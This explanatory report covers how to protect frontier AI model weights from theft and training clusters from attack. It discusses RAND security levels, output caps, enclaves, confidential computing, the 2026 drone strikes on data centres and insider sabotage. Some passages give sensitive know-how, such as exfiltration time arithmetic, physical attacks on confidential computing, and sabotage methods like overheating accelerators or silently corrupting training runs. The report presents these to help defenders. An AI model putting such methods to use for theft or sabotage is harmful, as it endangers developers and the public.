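RAND tightens its limits on outgoing data as the security level (SL) rises. At SL3, an output cap is one of several permitted ways for researchers to work with weights, and RAND suggests keeping total output below 1 percent of the weights' size per year. At SL4, hardware must limit the output of every continuous connection out of the protected area, for example to 5 percent of the weights' size per year. At SL5, no more than 50 gigabytes a month may leave the isolated network by any means, including drives and paper.

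How much protection the SL5 limit gives depends on what the thief needs. At 50 gigabytes a month, stealing two terabytes of weights would take 40 months, and stealing a rounded copy would take 10. Some models consist of many specialised parts, only a few of which work on any one word, and RAND warns that a quarter of such a model might be dangerous by itself. Stealing a quarter of the rounded copy would take two and a half months. RAND therefore advises developers setting a cap to assume that the effective size of the weights is at most a tenth of the actual size.

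Some experts RAND interviewed called caps extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. They may have disagreed partly because they were imagining different sites. Five percent of two terabytes a year is about 25 kilobits a second, slower than an old dial-up modem. At roughly four bytes per token, that is enough for about 800 tokens a second, or 16 people each receiving 50.

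| Simultaneous users | Outgoing text | Time to send 2 terabytes at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 25 kilobits a second | 20 years |
| 625 | 1 megabit a second | 185 days |
| 1 million | 1.6 gigabits a second | 2.8 hours |

Compression would allow more users under the same cap on outgoing data, and a larger model would allow a higher cap for the same protection. Even so, a cap suits a research site or a small government service much better than a site with a million users. A large public service has to rely more on inspecting outgoing data, because its normal traffic is large enough to hide a copy of the weights.

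### Weight Enclaves

The last defence in the draft SL5 standard is a cap on outgoing data, enforced by the hardware around a Weight Enclave. The cap is so low that stealing the weights should take too long to be worthwhile, even if nobody notices the attempt. Thiergart and colleagues have not set a figure for the cap, which depends on the size of the model and the expected attacker.

An enclave holds only the systems that need direct access to the weights, and sits inside a larger network that has no outside connections. Each enclave must fit in one building and has no direct network link to other enclaves, though several buildings can share the larger network.

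Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to stay under the cap. Software inside the enclave could remove the long working notes a model writes before answering, or summarise thousands of test results. A protected model could also write a brief plan for an experiment for less capable models outside the enclave to carry out. These methods assume that the weights are far larger than the useful output, and the draft calls for other controls where they are not.

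Training one model across several buildings would be difficult under these rules, because the sites would need to exchange updates that can be as large as the weights, and transfers above the cap have to travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that staff could carry drives between the sites once a day. Present methods exchange updates far more often, so developers would have to change how they train.

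Guards at the exit who normally stop every drive would also have to let some through, and a thief could try to add one to an approved shipment. The operator can reduce the risk by matching each drive to a signed transfer order, using two couriers and sending the key separately.

Network isolation can fail by accident. An expert told RAND that classified networks that test their own isolation record about 300 unintended communications with the outside a year. RAND recommends similar tests at SL4, using software inside the protected area that constantly tries to contact a computer on the internet. If the software succeeds, the operator has found a gap, possibly before a thief does.

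### Secure inference data centres

The draft SL5 network has no systems that the public can reach, so a developer could not use it to sell access to a protected model. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a separate kind of building for running finished models, called a secure inference data centre. It would meet SL5 and protect the weights, algorithms and data that users send.

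The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and connects them with data diodes, which are links that carry data in only one direction. A typical diode has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and a sensor at the other, with no equipment for sending anything back. A hacker can change the settings of a firewall because it is software, but can't reverse the direction of a diode because the sensor can't emit light.

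A data diode that points inward can deliver questions without letting anything out. The answers must leave by another link, and an attacker who controlled the computer feeding that link could use it to send out the weights. An outgoing diode therefore needs a cap or a strict check on what passes through it. RAND also includes formal methods, which use mathematical proof to show that a component does only what its specification allows. Such proofs are easier for simple components, so the design leaves out every feature the site doesn't need.

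These buildings would be inconvenient to use. RAND lists limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access among the constraints, and recommends the buildings for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than general use. Fixed software would be especially awkward for a developer that improves its model every few weeks.

RAND says that operators could now use proven technology to build an SL5 site that only runs a finished model. This is compatible with its 2024 judgement that SL5 was unachievable, because such a site has a much simpler job than a company that trains models, studies them and serves the public. But nobody has yet shown that a working site can resist a top-priority state operation, and for now RAND recommends starting detailed design and prototyping.

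### Confidential computing

Confidential computing protects data while a computer is using it. The chip keeps the data encrypted except inside a protected area, so the server's owner, administrators and operating system should be unable to read it. Before releasing the key to the weights, the developer can request a signed statement of the chip's identity and the software it is running, a step called attestation.

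For model weights, RAND wants the protected area to create the key and never release it. Only approved code should run there, and it should output only the model's answers. Many of RAND's experts independently called confidential computing a strategic next step, although in mid-2024 they did not consider the versions for GPUs ready for regular use. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked leaders in industry, government and civil society to rank possible projects. Confidential computing came fourth in importance and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth.

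Manufacturers of commercial versions generally don't promise resistance to physical attacks. They designed these products mainly for cloud customers who worry about hackers, other customers and dishonest administrators, and who assume the building's security will keep strangers away from the hardware. Protecting the chips, memory and wiring against someone who can open the server would add cost and might slow the machine down. The need for cooling makes this protection harder still, as it does for the tamper-responsive enclosures Petrie and Aarne describe.

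In 2025, academic teams with physical access to the machines defeated the protection in current Intel and AMD server processors. One team showed that the weakness also undermined attestation for Nvidia's GPUs. The manufacturers replied that such attacks were outside the scope of their products. In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues wrote that commercial products still excluded physical attacks from their scope, and that Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs depended on the server's main processor for part of their protection.

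Confidential computing works best against remote attackers and administrators, but it still needs physical controls, such as rack locks and escorts, to keep people away from the hardware. A tenant in a rented hall should be particularly careful, because the landlord's technicians may have the physical access that the manufacturer excludes from its threat model.

Approved code can also leak weights if someone misuses it. RAND gives the example of a program that reads a single weight, which is harmless once but reveals the whole model if someone repeats it for every weight. Thiergart and colleagues suggest having the chip check the order of operations, or joining many operations into fixed blocks that an attacker can't rearrange. They warn that new security features in chips take years to develop, so developers need to ask for them while the manufacturer is still designing the chip.

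### The cost to research

Strict protection of model weights slows down the people who improve the models. Researchers who study how a model works often need to read its weights directly. RAND says that popular software for this research and for debugging would break its SL3 rules because the software gives users full access.

RAND describes three ways for researchers to work with model weights. They can use a small set of approved functions that are difficult to misuse. They can run any code in a secure environment that limits output to a small quota, such as a gigabyte a month. Or they can work freely in a room with no outside connections, where guards stop people from bringing storage drives in or out. The room is the most flexible choice but costs more, and a company with hundreds of researchers would struggle to provide enough space.

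Experts also disagree about how many people should have access to the weights. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. RAND's SL3 figures are a compromise that allows up to 100 people to run code under an output quota, 50 to enter an isolated room and 20 to copy the weights. Better tools may narrow the disagreement, because people who can run experiments without reading the weights are much less of a risk.

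The SL5 draft is stricter. It bans interactive coding in Weight Enclaves, so researchers used to changing a line and rerunning the code a minute later would have to wait while others test and sign the new code. Experiments that don't need direct access to the weights can run outside the enclave under looser rules. Much ordinary research would therefore avoid these delays, but research on the internals of the most capable models probably wouldn't.

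Few developers will accept such delays while their rivals avoid them. The task force behind the draft therefore wants developers to prepare early, so that they can switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Walls, shielding and chips need the early start because they take years to plan, whereas a ban on interactive coding could start in a day. A thief may still steal the weights before a developer makes the switch.

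### Known leaks and the likelier route

The publicly confirmed losses involved copies that developers had already let out of their control, not break-ins. Someone posted the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model online in 2023, after Meta had given the model to approved researchers. Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its older models, which became public in January 2024. Stronger physical security at the developers' data centres would not have prevented either leak.

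RAND had counted one or two irreversible leaks of model weights by mid-2024. It listed no confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights by hackers, spies or burglars, but one may have happened since. The lack of confirmed cases is also weak evidence that no thefts have occurred, since the owner of copied weights may never notice or may not tell anyone. IAPS notes that OpenAI chose not to inform the authorities about a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker was acting alone and had no link to a foreign government.

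Most thieves will probably try the network first, because they can work from a country that won't extradite them, try many times and reuse their tools on other victims. RAND estimates that a crime syndicate is more likely to succeed in deceiving an employee than in reaching a sensitive system in person. RAND also cites a database of more than 20,000 American data breaches, of which almost 12 percent had a physical element. That figure is only a rough guide, because most of those breaches had nothing to do with AI and the database may define "physical" differently.

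Physical theft looks more attractive once a developer has protected its network well. A state can anonymously hire local criminals to break into a poorly secured site instead of risking its own officers. In 2007, masked robbers attacked a guard at a Chicago data centre and stole servers, in the fourth break-in there in two years. They were after equipment worth thousands of dollars, and frontier model weights would be worth far more.

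A developer at about SL3 will probably prevent more theft by spending money on reducing the number of copies of the weights, limiting access to them and capping outgoing data than by spending it on a stronger fence. Device bans, rack alarms and exit screening should be a close second priority, because capping outgoing data makes them more important. A fence still gives some protection against theft of whole servers. None of these measures fully protects the ideas behind a model, which can leak through a conversation or a visible screen, according to RAND's report on research insights.

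### Developers' commitments

Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). These frameworks describe how a company plans to manage risks as its models become more capable, and several include security for weights. Most of these measures were voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to make some of them legal requirements.

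Anthropic applied a stricter security standard when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It described limits on outgoing bandwidth as one of the main protections, because model weights are large files that take longer to steal over a slow connection. The standard covered most non-state attackers but not sophisticated insiders or the most capable states, and the company's August 2026 account of its defences had similar exclusions.

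Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommends security levels from RAND's scale for models that reach certain dangerous capabilities. It also argues that one developer's security is worth much less to society if others don't match it, since a thief can go to whichever company has the weakest protection. This is fair for models of similar ability, but it also gives every developer a reason to wait for the others to act first.

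AI companies' public security commitments mostly describe the attackers a company intends to stop, and give much less detail about doors, guards and racks. Some secrecy is sensible, because a detailed plan would help a thief. An independent inspector could check the physical controls in confidence and publish only the security level those controls meet. In a rented data centre, the inspection would have to include the landlord and the cloud provider, because a developer can't guarantee that its weights are protected if another company's technician can open the rack unobserved.

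## Protecting training infrastructure from attack and sabotage

An attacker who only wants to stop a training run can ignore most of the rack locks and exit searches that protect model weights. In 2026, Iranian, Russian and Ukrainian forces attacked data centres from the air, so fences, gates and vehicle barriers could not delay them.

### The Gulf strikes

In early March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Another landed close enough to a data centre in Bahrain to damage it. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) describes the strikes as retaliation for a US-Israeli military campaign. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military, according to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026).

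Amazon reported structural damage, disrupted power and, in some places, water damage from firefighting. Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026) adds, citing earlier internal reporting, that one site lost 14 server racks and that cooling also failed. If that figure is right, the strike destroyed only a small part of the site's equipment, since a large data centre has thousands of racks. Water damage and the loss of power and cooling probably kept much of the rest out of use.

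The outage lasted far longer than the first reports suggested. On 3 March, Amazon said recovery in the UAE was making progress. In April it lost a second availability zone in Bahrain, which took the whole region offline. An availability zone is one or more data centres that are physically separate from the other zones in the region. On 30 April, Amazon said full recovery could take nearly half a year. It had stopped charging customers, waiving about $150 million in fees for March alone.

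On 15 September, Amazon said it could not restore data held only in Bahrain, or only in one of the UAE's three zones. It was still working on the other two UAE zones and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027. Most customers had already recovered from backups or by copying data they could still reach. Careem, a Dubai-based ride-hailing company, moved its services to other Amazon regions overnight.

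Separate zones gave less protection than customers might have expected. Amazon's zones within a region are all within 100 kilometres of each other (Chan, 2026, *Iran’s revenge*). That distance is usually enough to keep a fire or a burst pipe from affecting two zones, but an air force can attack several zones in one campaign. Amazon said the damage in Bahrain exceeded what its backup design could withstand.

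### Strikes in Ukraine and Russia

Russia and Ukraine attacked each other's data centres repeatedly in the second half of 2026.

| Date | Site | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| July | A major data centre in Kyiv | Several internet providers fully or partly stopped service |
| 25 September | Datagroup, Kyiv | Damage, but services continued from backup sites |
| 26 September | Cosmonova, Kyiv | Shutdown that interrupted several television channels |
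| 8 October | Yandex, Sasovo | Fire and complete shutdown |
| 9 October | Yandex, Kaluga | Several modules out of action |
| 11 October | Yandex, Vladimir | Complete shutdown |
| 14 October | Sberbank, Balakovo | No reported disruption to services |

Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026) describes the two September strikes, which hit office buildings in the same city a day apart. Datagroup's customers kept their services because the company had working backup sites.

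Yandex, Russia's leading internet company, lost all or part of three of its six data centres in four days. The Ukrainian drone maker Fire Point, quoted in Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026), said the one in Kaluga is Yandex's largest, with a design capacity of 63 megawatts. An industry source cited in The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026) said replacing the damaged equipment could take six months.

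The three sites held all of Yandex's supercomputers, which train its language models on Nvidia A100 chips that are hard to replace because of Western sanctions. Specialists quoted in Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026) believed that the company's computing capacity had been seriously damaged, even if the flames never reached the supercomputers' racks. The cooling system blows outside air through the servers, so it could have covered the circuit boards with soot, which conducts electricity and can cause short circuits.

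On 26 October, Yandex said that none of the three supercomputers was damaged and that it had moved them to more secure places (The Moscow Times, *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says*, 2026). The company knows more than outside specialists, but it has a reason to reassure customers and investors. Even by its own account, the machines were not yet back online, so the attacks had interrupted their use for more than two weeks without destroying any chips.

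Two weeks later, Yandex said it could not restore 2.84 percent of its cloud customers' data. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) estimates the loss at up to about 100,000 terabytes. Customers who had used the company's backup tools lost nothing. Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost* reports that Yandex has since made backups the default and opened new availability zones at secret locations.

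Some Russian commentators argued that Sberbank, the country's largest bank, avoided disruption because it protected its data centre better than Yandex did (KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*). This is weak evidence for hardening, because the bank may have had little running at the Balakovo site to disrupt. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* describes the site as still under construction, and its planned supercomputer is not due to start until 2027.

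### Detecting and stopping drones

Drone defence, like fence security, depends on timely detection, but nothing delays the drone after the alarm. Iran's Shahed-136 attack drone flies at about 185 kilometres an hour, so a radar that detects it 10 kilometres away gives the defenders a little over three minutes to respond.

Radar can detect a drone that sends no signals, though it has difficulty detecting low-flying drones and may mistake birds for drones. Radio receivers are cheaper, but they mostly detect the link between a drone and its pilot, so they can miss a drone that follows a programmed route. Cameras and microphones help confirm an alarm at short range. An operator that combines these methods will miss fewer drones but will have more nuisance alarms to check.

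Jamming can break a small drone's control link or its satellite navigation. It works less well against drones that steer by comparing the ground with stored images. Guns, missiles and interceptor drones can destroy a drone in flight, but the wreckage, sometimes including the warhead, may still fall on the data centre's electrical transformers.

Most data centre operators cannot legally use these weapons. US law treats a drone as an aircraft, so shooting one down can be a federal crime. Private companies are also barred from jamming radio signals, and using equipment that reads the contents of a drone's signals may break wiretapping laws. Congress has exempted certain federal departments from these restrictions, and in December 2025 it extended the exemption to state and local police who complete federal training. An American operator can watch for drones and call the police, but they are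 unlikely to arrive within three minutes. Private jamming is also illegal in the UK.

A proposed US rule, Section 2209, would let certain facilities ask the Federal Aviation Administration to restrict drone flights nearby, according to *Drones are the next big security challenge for critical infrastructure* (Swisher, 2026). Swisher works for a company that sells drone-tracking services. The rule would help guards and police deal with careless hobbyists and people filming the site, but it would not deter a government at war. Any drone that still entered the restricted area would deserve more suspicion.

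### Nets, walls and burial

Nets and screens need no special legal powers. They are meant to catch a drone or set off its warhead before it reaches the equipment. By the cube-root rule for blast, if a 50-kilogram charge explodes ten metres from a wall instead of two, the peak pressure at the wall falls to about that of a 0.4-kilogram charge at two metres. Fragments and burning fuel can still get through, however, and a heavy drone may tear a light net.

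Russia has tried nets, metal barriers and smoke screens at important sites, according to *Russian data centers face new security requirements amid Ukraine's drone threats* (Antoniuk, 2026). In a leaked document, the oil company Rosneft conceded that many such defences could not guarantee safety from explosions or debris. Smoke can hide a building from a drone's camera but does not stop a drone flying to satellite coordinates.

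Some Russian data centres have concentrated on protecting their outdoor equipment. This makes sense because one damaged transformer can stop a hall of undamaged computers. Operators can put blast walls between transformers, space generators apart, and keep spare parts at another site.

A successful strike causes a fire, a flood and a power failure inside the building at the same time. Fire walls and floor drains limit the damage, as they would after an accident. Dampers can also close the outside-air intakes as soon as detectors sense smoke, which keeps soot off the circuit boards but forces air-cooled servers to shut down quickly. The specialists who discussed Yandex thought liquid cooling offered better protection in a fire.

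The UAE is considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Several metres of earth or rock can protect chips and stored data from most drones. But nearly all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, which has to be carried to the surface. The chillers, generators and substation would mostly stay above ground, where an attacker could still destroy them. Burial is more attractive for a country that cannot easily buy new accelerators, because it protects the parts that are hardest to replace.

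### Operators or governments

The strongest case for operators hardening their data centres is to limit secondary damage. Amazon's losses included water damage and power and cooling failures, which better compartments or more separate power routes might have reduced. Operators also face attackers with far less firepower than Iran. A net and a fire wall could defeat a small commercial drone carrying a homemade bomb, though they might not stop a military drone.

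Data centre operators are in a much weaker position against an army. The Council on Foreign Relations article argues that data centres are large, fixed and hard to conceal, and that neither Amazon nor the other American cloud companies in the Gulf can reasonably promise customers that attacks will not disrupt service again. An attacker can send more drones or larger warheads, and can strike again after repairs. Air defence needs wide radar coverage and people with authority to shoot, so in practice a government has to provide it.

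Russia has put much of the responsibility on companies. A decree that President Vladimir Putin signed in August 2026 lets the government temporarily take over critical infrastructure if its operator fails to protect it adequately, including from drones. Antoniuk reports that the rules also affect data centres, especially those hosting systems for government agencies and banks. The threat of a takeover gives owners a reason to spend money on nets and walls, but it does not provide air defences. In October, after the attacks on Yandex, Russia's digital ministry said it was discussing protection with the military.

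Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states at war to take feasible precautions to protect civilian objects under their control. It allows attacks only on military objectives, which can include a data centre if it contributes effectively to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage. Iran and the United States have not ratified the protocol, though many lawyers consider these rules binding on all states. Training models beside military computing may make it easier to justify attacking a developer's equipment, so separate sites would be safer.

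Governments may not have enough air defences for every data centre, and power stations and cities also need them. Iran has explicitly threatened the Stargate UAE campus, a project involving OpenAI that was originally meant to cover ten square miles. The plan is reportedly under review, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article. Iran's security chief warned in October that data centres and undersea cables would be targets if fighting resumed.

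Insurance can cover some of the financial loss from an attack, but it can't replace the chips or the lost months. Ordinary property policies usually exclude war, and separate war cover in the Gulf has become more expensive. A developer choosing a site should therefore ask which government would defend it, and whether the company could continue operating if that defence failed. Hardening is worth buying mainly to stop small attacks and limit the damage from larger ones.

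### Sabotage from within

An insider can do similar damage without a drone, and may be able to hide the cause. The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010. It damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium plant by changing their speed while showing operators recordings of normal readings. No comparable attack on an AI training cluster is publicly known, but the same method could work on cooling equipment.

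| Sabotage | First sign | Controls most likely to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Turning off power or coolant | The run stops at once | Plant-room access logs, cameras and a record of commands |
| Making the coolant slightly too warm | More failures over weeks or months | Independent temperature sensors and two-person approval of settings |
| Loosening or cutting cables | Restarts or slower training | Rack logs compared with the time of each fault |
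| Planting a device | Possibly nothing until it acts | Delivery inspections, device sweeps and photographs of approved racks |
| Altering an accelerator or its software | A slightly worse model, if anything | Identity checks, seals and repeated calculations |
| Altering a checkpoint | Possibly nothing until the next restart | A digital signature stored elsewhere |

A saboteur could wear out accelerators early by running them slightly too warm. This is harder to notice than turning off the coolant, which makes accelerators overheat within seconds and shut themselves down. As a rough engineering rule, electronics that run 10°C hotter wear out about twice as fast, and staff might blame the extra failures on a bad batch of chips. The operator should compare the control system's readings with those from the accelerators' own temperature sensors and from thermometers on separate wiring, because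 a saboteur may have falsified one set of readings.

Ordinary faults can also conceal deliberate damage to cables. When Meta trained Llama 3, network switches and cables caused 35 of its 419 unexpected interruptions, or about one every day and a half. A technician who damaged one cable a week would hardly change that rate. Comparing who opened racks shortly before they failed is more useful than counting who was near faults, since honest technicians go to racks that have already failed.

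A planted device could stay inactive for months and then switch off many servers at once. Inspecting deliveries may let the operator find it before installation. Using equipment from several production batches also limits the damage if one batch contains hidden devices, but it gives the operator more versions of hardware to test and repair.

Slow corruption of a training run is the hardest kind of sabotage to detect, because the machines keep working. Meta attributed six training interruptions to a similar but accidental fault called silent data corruption, in which a chip produces wrong results without reporting an error. A saboteur could corrupt a run deliberately by altering an accelerator, its software or the training data.

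Door and rack logs can show who had an opportunity to alter the hardware, but not whether its calculations are wrong. To check the calculations, the operator can repeat a random sample of training steps on different machines and compare the results. Suppose a planted device corrupts one step in 1,000, and the operator rechecks one step in 100. The rechecks will catch a corrupted step about once every 100,000 steps, or about every 12 days if each step takes ten seconds.

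Machines can give slightly different answers to the same calculation for innocent reasons, such as adding numbers in a different order. The operator has to either use software that makes the calculation repeatable or allow small differences, and a careful saboteur could hide changes within them. Standard performance tests may eventually reveal the damage to the model, but an ordinary research mistake could also cause a disappointing result.

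### What an interruption costs

The damage from sabotage depends heavily on how long the outage lasts. If a cluster of 100,000 accelerators saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes, an abrupt stop loses 15 minutes of work on average, or 25,000 accelerator-hours. If the building is unusable for six months, the loss is 438 million accelerator-hours.

| Event | Accelerator-hours lost | Cost at $2 an hour |
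|---|---|---|
| Abrupt stop | 25,000 | $50,000 |
| Abrupt stop and one hour to restart | 125,000 | $250,000 |
| Discarding 12 days of corrupted training | 28.8 million | $57.6 million |
| Six months without the building | 438 million | $876 million |

These figures leave out repairs and new equipment. They also count every lost hour equally, although a delay late in a race between developers could matter more. Even so, hidden corruption that lasts 12 days wastes more than 1,000 times as much work as the average abrupt stop. A saboteur who cannot destroy the building therefore has good reason to introduce a subtle fault rather than cut a cable.

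Frequent checkpoints are still useful against ordinary faults. With 47 interruptions a day, as at Meta's rate, losing 15 minutes each time would waste almost half the cluster's working time. An operator would need to save more often or isolate faults without restarting the whole job.

A developer that loses its data centre and has no second cluster has to rent capacity, train more slowly or wait, even if it has a perfect checkpoint. Amazon's customers could move to its servers in other regions, but few companies have 100,000 spare accelerators. In Haranas's article, Justin Copie, head of a company that works with Amazon, describes computing capacity for AI as scarce.

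Dispersal reduces the largest loss possible at any one site. If a developer divides the 100,000 accelerators equally among five distant sites, a six-month outage at one site loses 87.6 million accelerator-hours instead of 438 million. Dispersal does not necessarily reduce the number of attacks, because it gives an attacker more sites to choose from. It helps most if the attacker has only enough drones for one or two sites. Yandex's experience shows that a state may be able to hit three sites in quick succession.

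Dispersed clusters are easier to use for separate jobs than for one large training run. A source cited in Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026) says Yandex's supercomputers can work in different places because they operate independently. The draft SL5 standard's cap on outgoing data would make a single run across five sites especially difficult.

### Off-site checkpoints and the risk of theft

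An off-site checkpoint can survive the loss of the building, but it also gives a thief another place to steal the weights.

The invented figures below show how the two risks change. They are based on each site having a 5 percent chance of destruction and a 1 percent chance of theft per year, with events at different sites being independent. The copy at the training site counts as the first copy.

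| Sites with a copy | Chance of losing every copy | Chance that a thief gets at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 2% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 3% |

The second copy removes most of the risk of loss. The third lowers that risk by less than a quarter of a percentage point but raises the risk of theft by almost a full point. Since theft is also harder to undo than loss, two sites look better than three on these figures, provided that one attack is unlikely to reach both. The Bahrain strikes show the risk of choosing two sites in the same small country.

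Encryption eases the conflict, because a backup site doesn't have to run the model, so the developer can store the encrypted checkpoint there and keep the key elsewhere. The developer needs at least two copies of the key in different places, since losing the only key is as bad as losing the checkpoint. Those places need strong protection too, because a key is short enough to write on a piece of paper.

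Sending backups off site can also conflict with theft controls. Hourly backups are feasible over a fast connection, but a 10-terabyte checkpoint would take two and a half years to send if outbound traffic were capped at 1 megabit a second. The developer would have to send encrypted drives by courier instead. With one delivery a day, the developer would lose about 12 hours of progress on average if the training site were destroyed, plus the time the latest drives spent in transit. This loss would be at least 1.2 million accelerator-hours, which is less than 1 percent of the loss from six months without the building.

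If sabotage corrupts a training run slowly, the newest backup may be useless because it contains the same errors. A developer that keeps only the last week's checkpoints cannot go back to a clean one if it discovers the sabotage 12 days after it began. It could keep one checkpoint from each week for several months and store them all at the same backup site. The extra files would increase the risk of theft only slightly, since a thief who reached the site's storage room would probably take the latest weights anyway.
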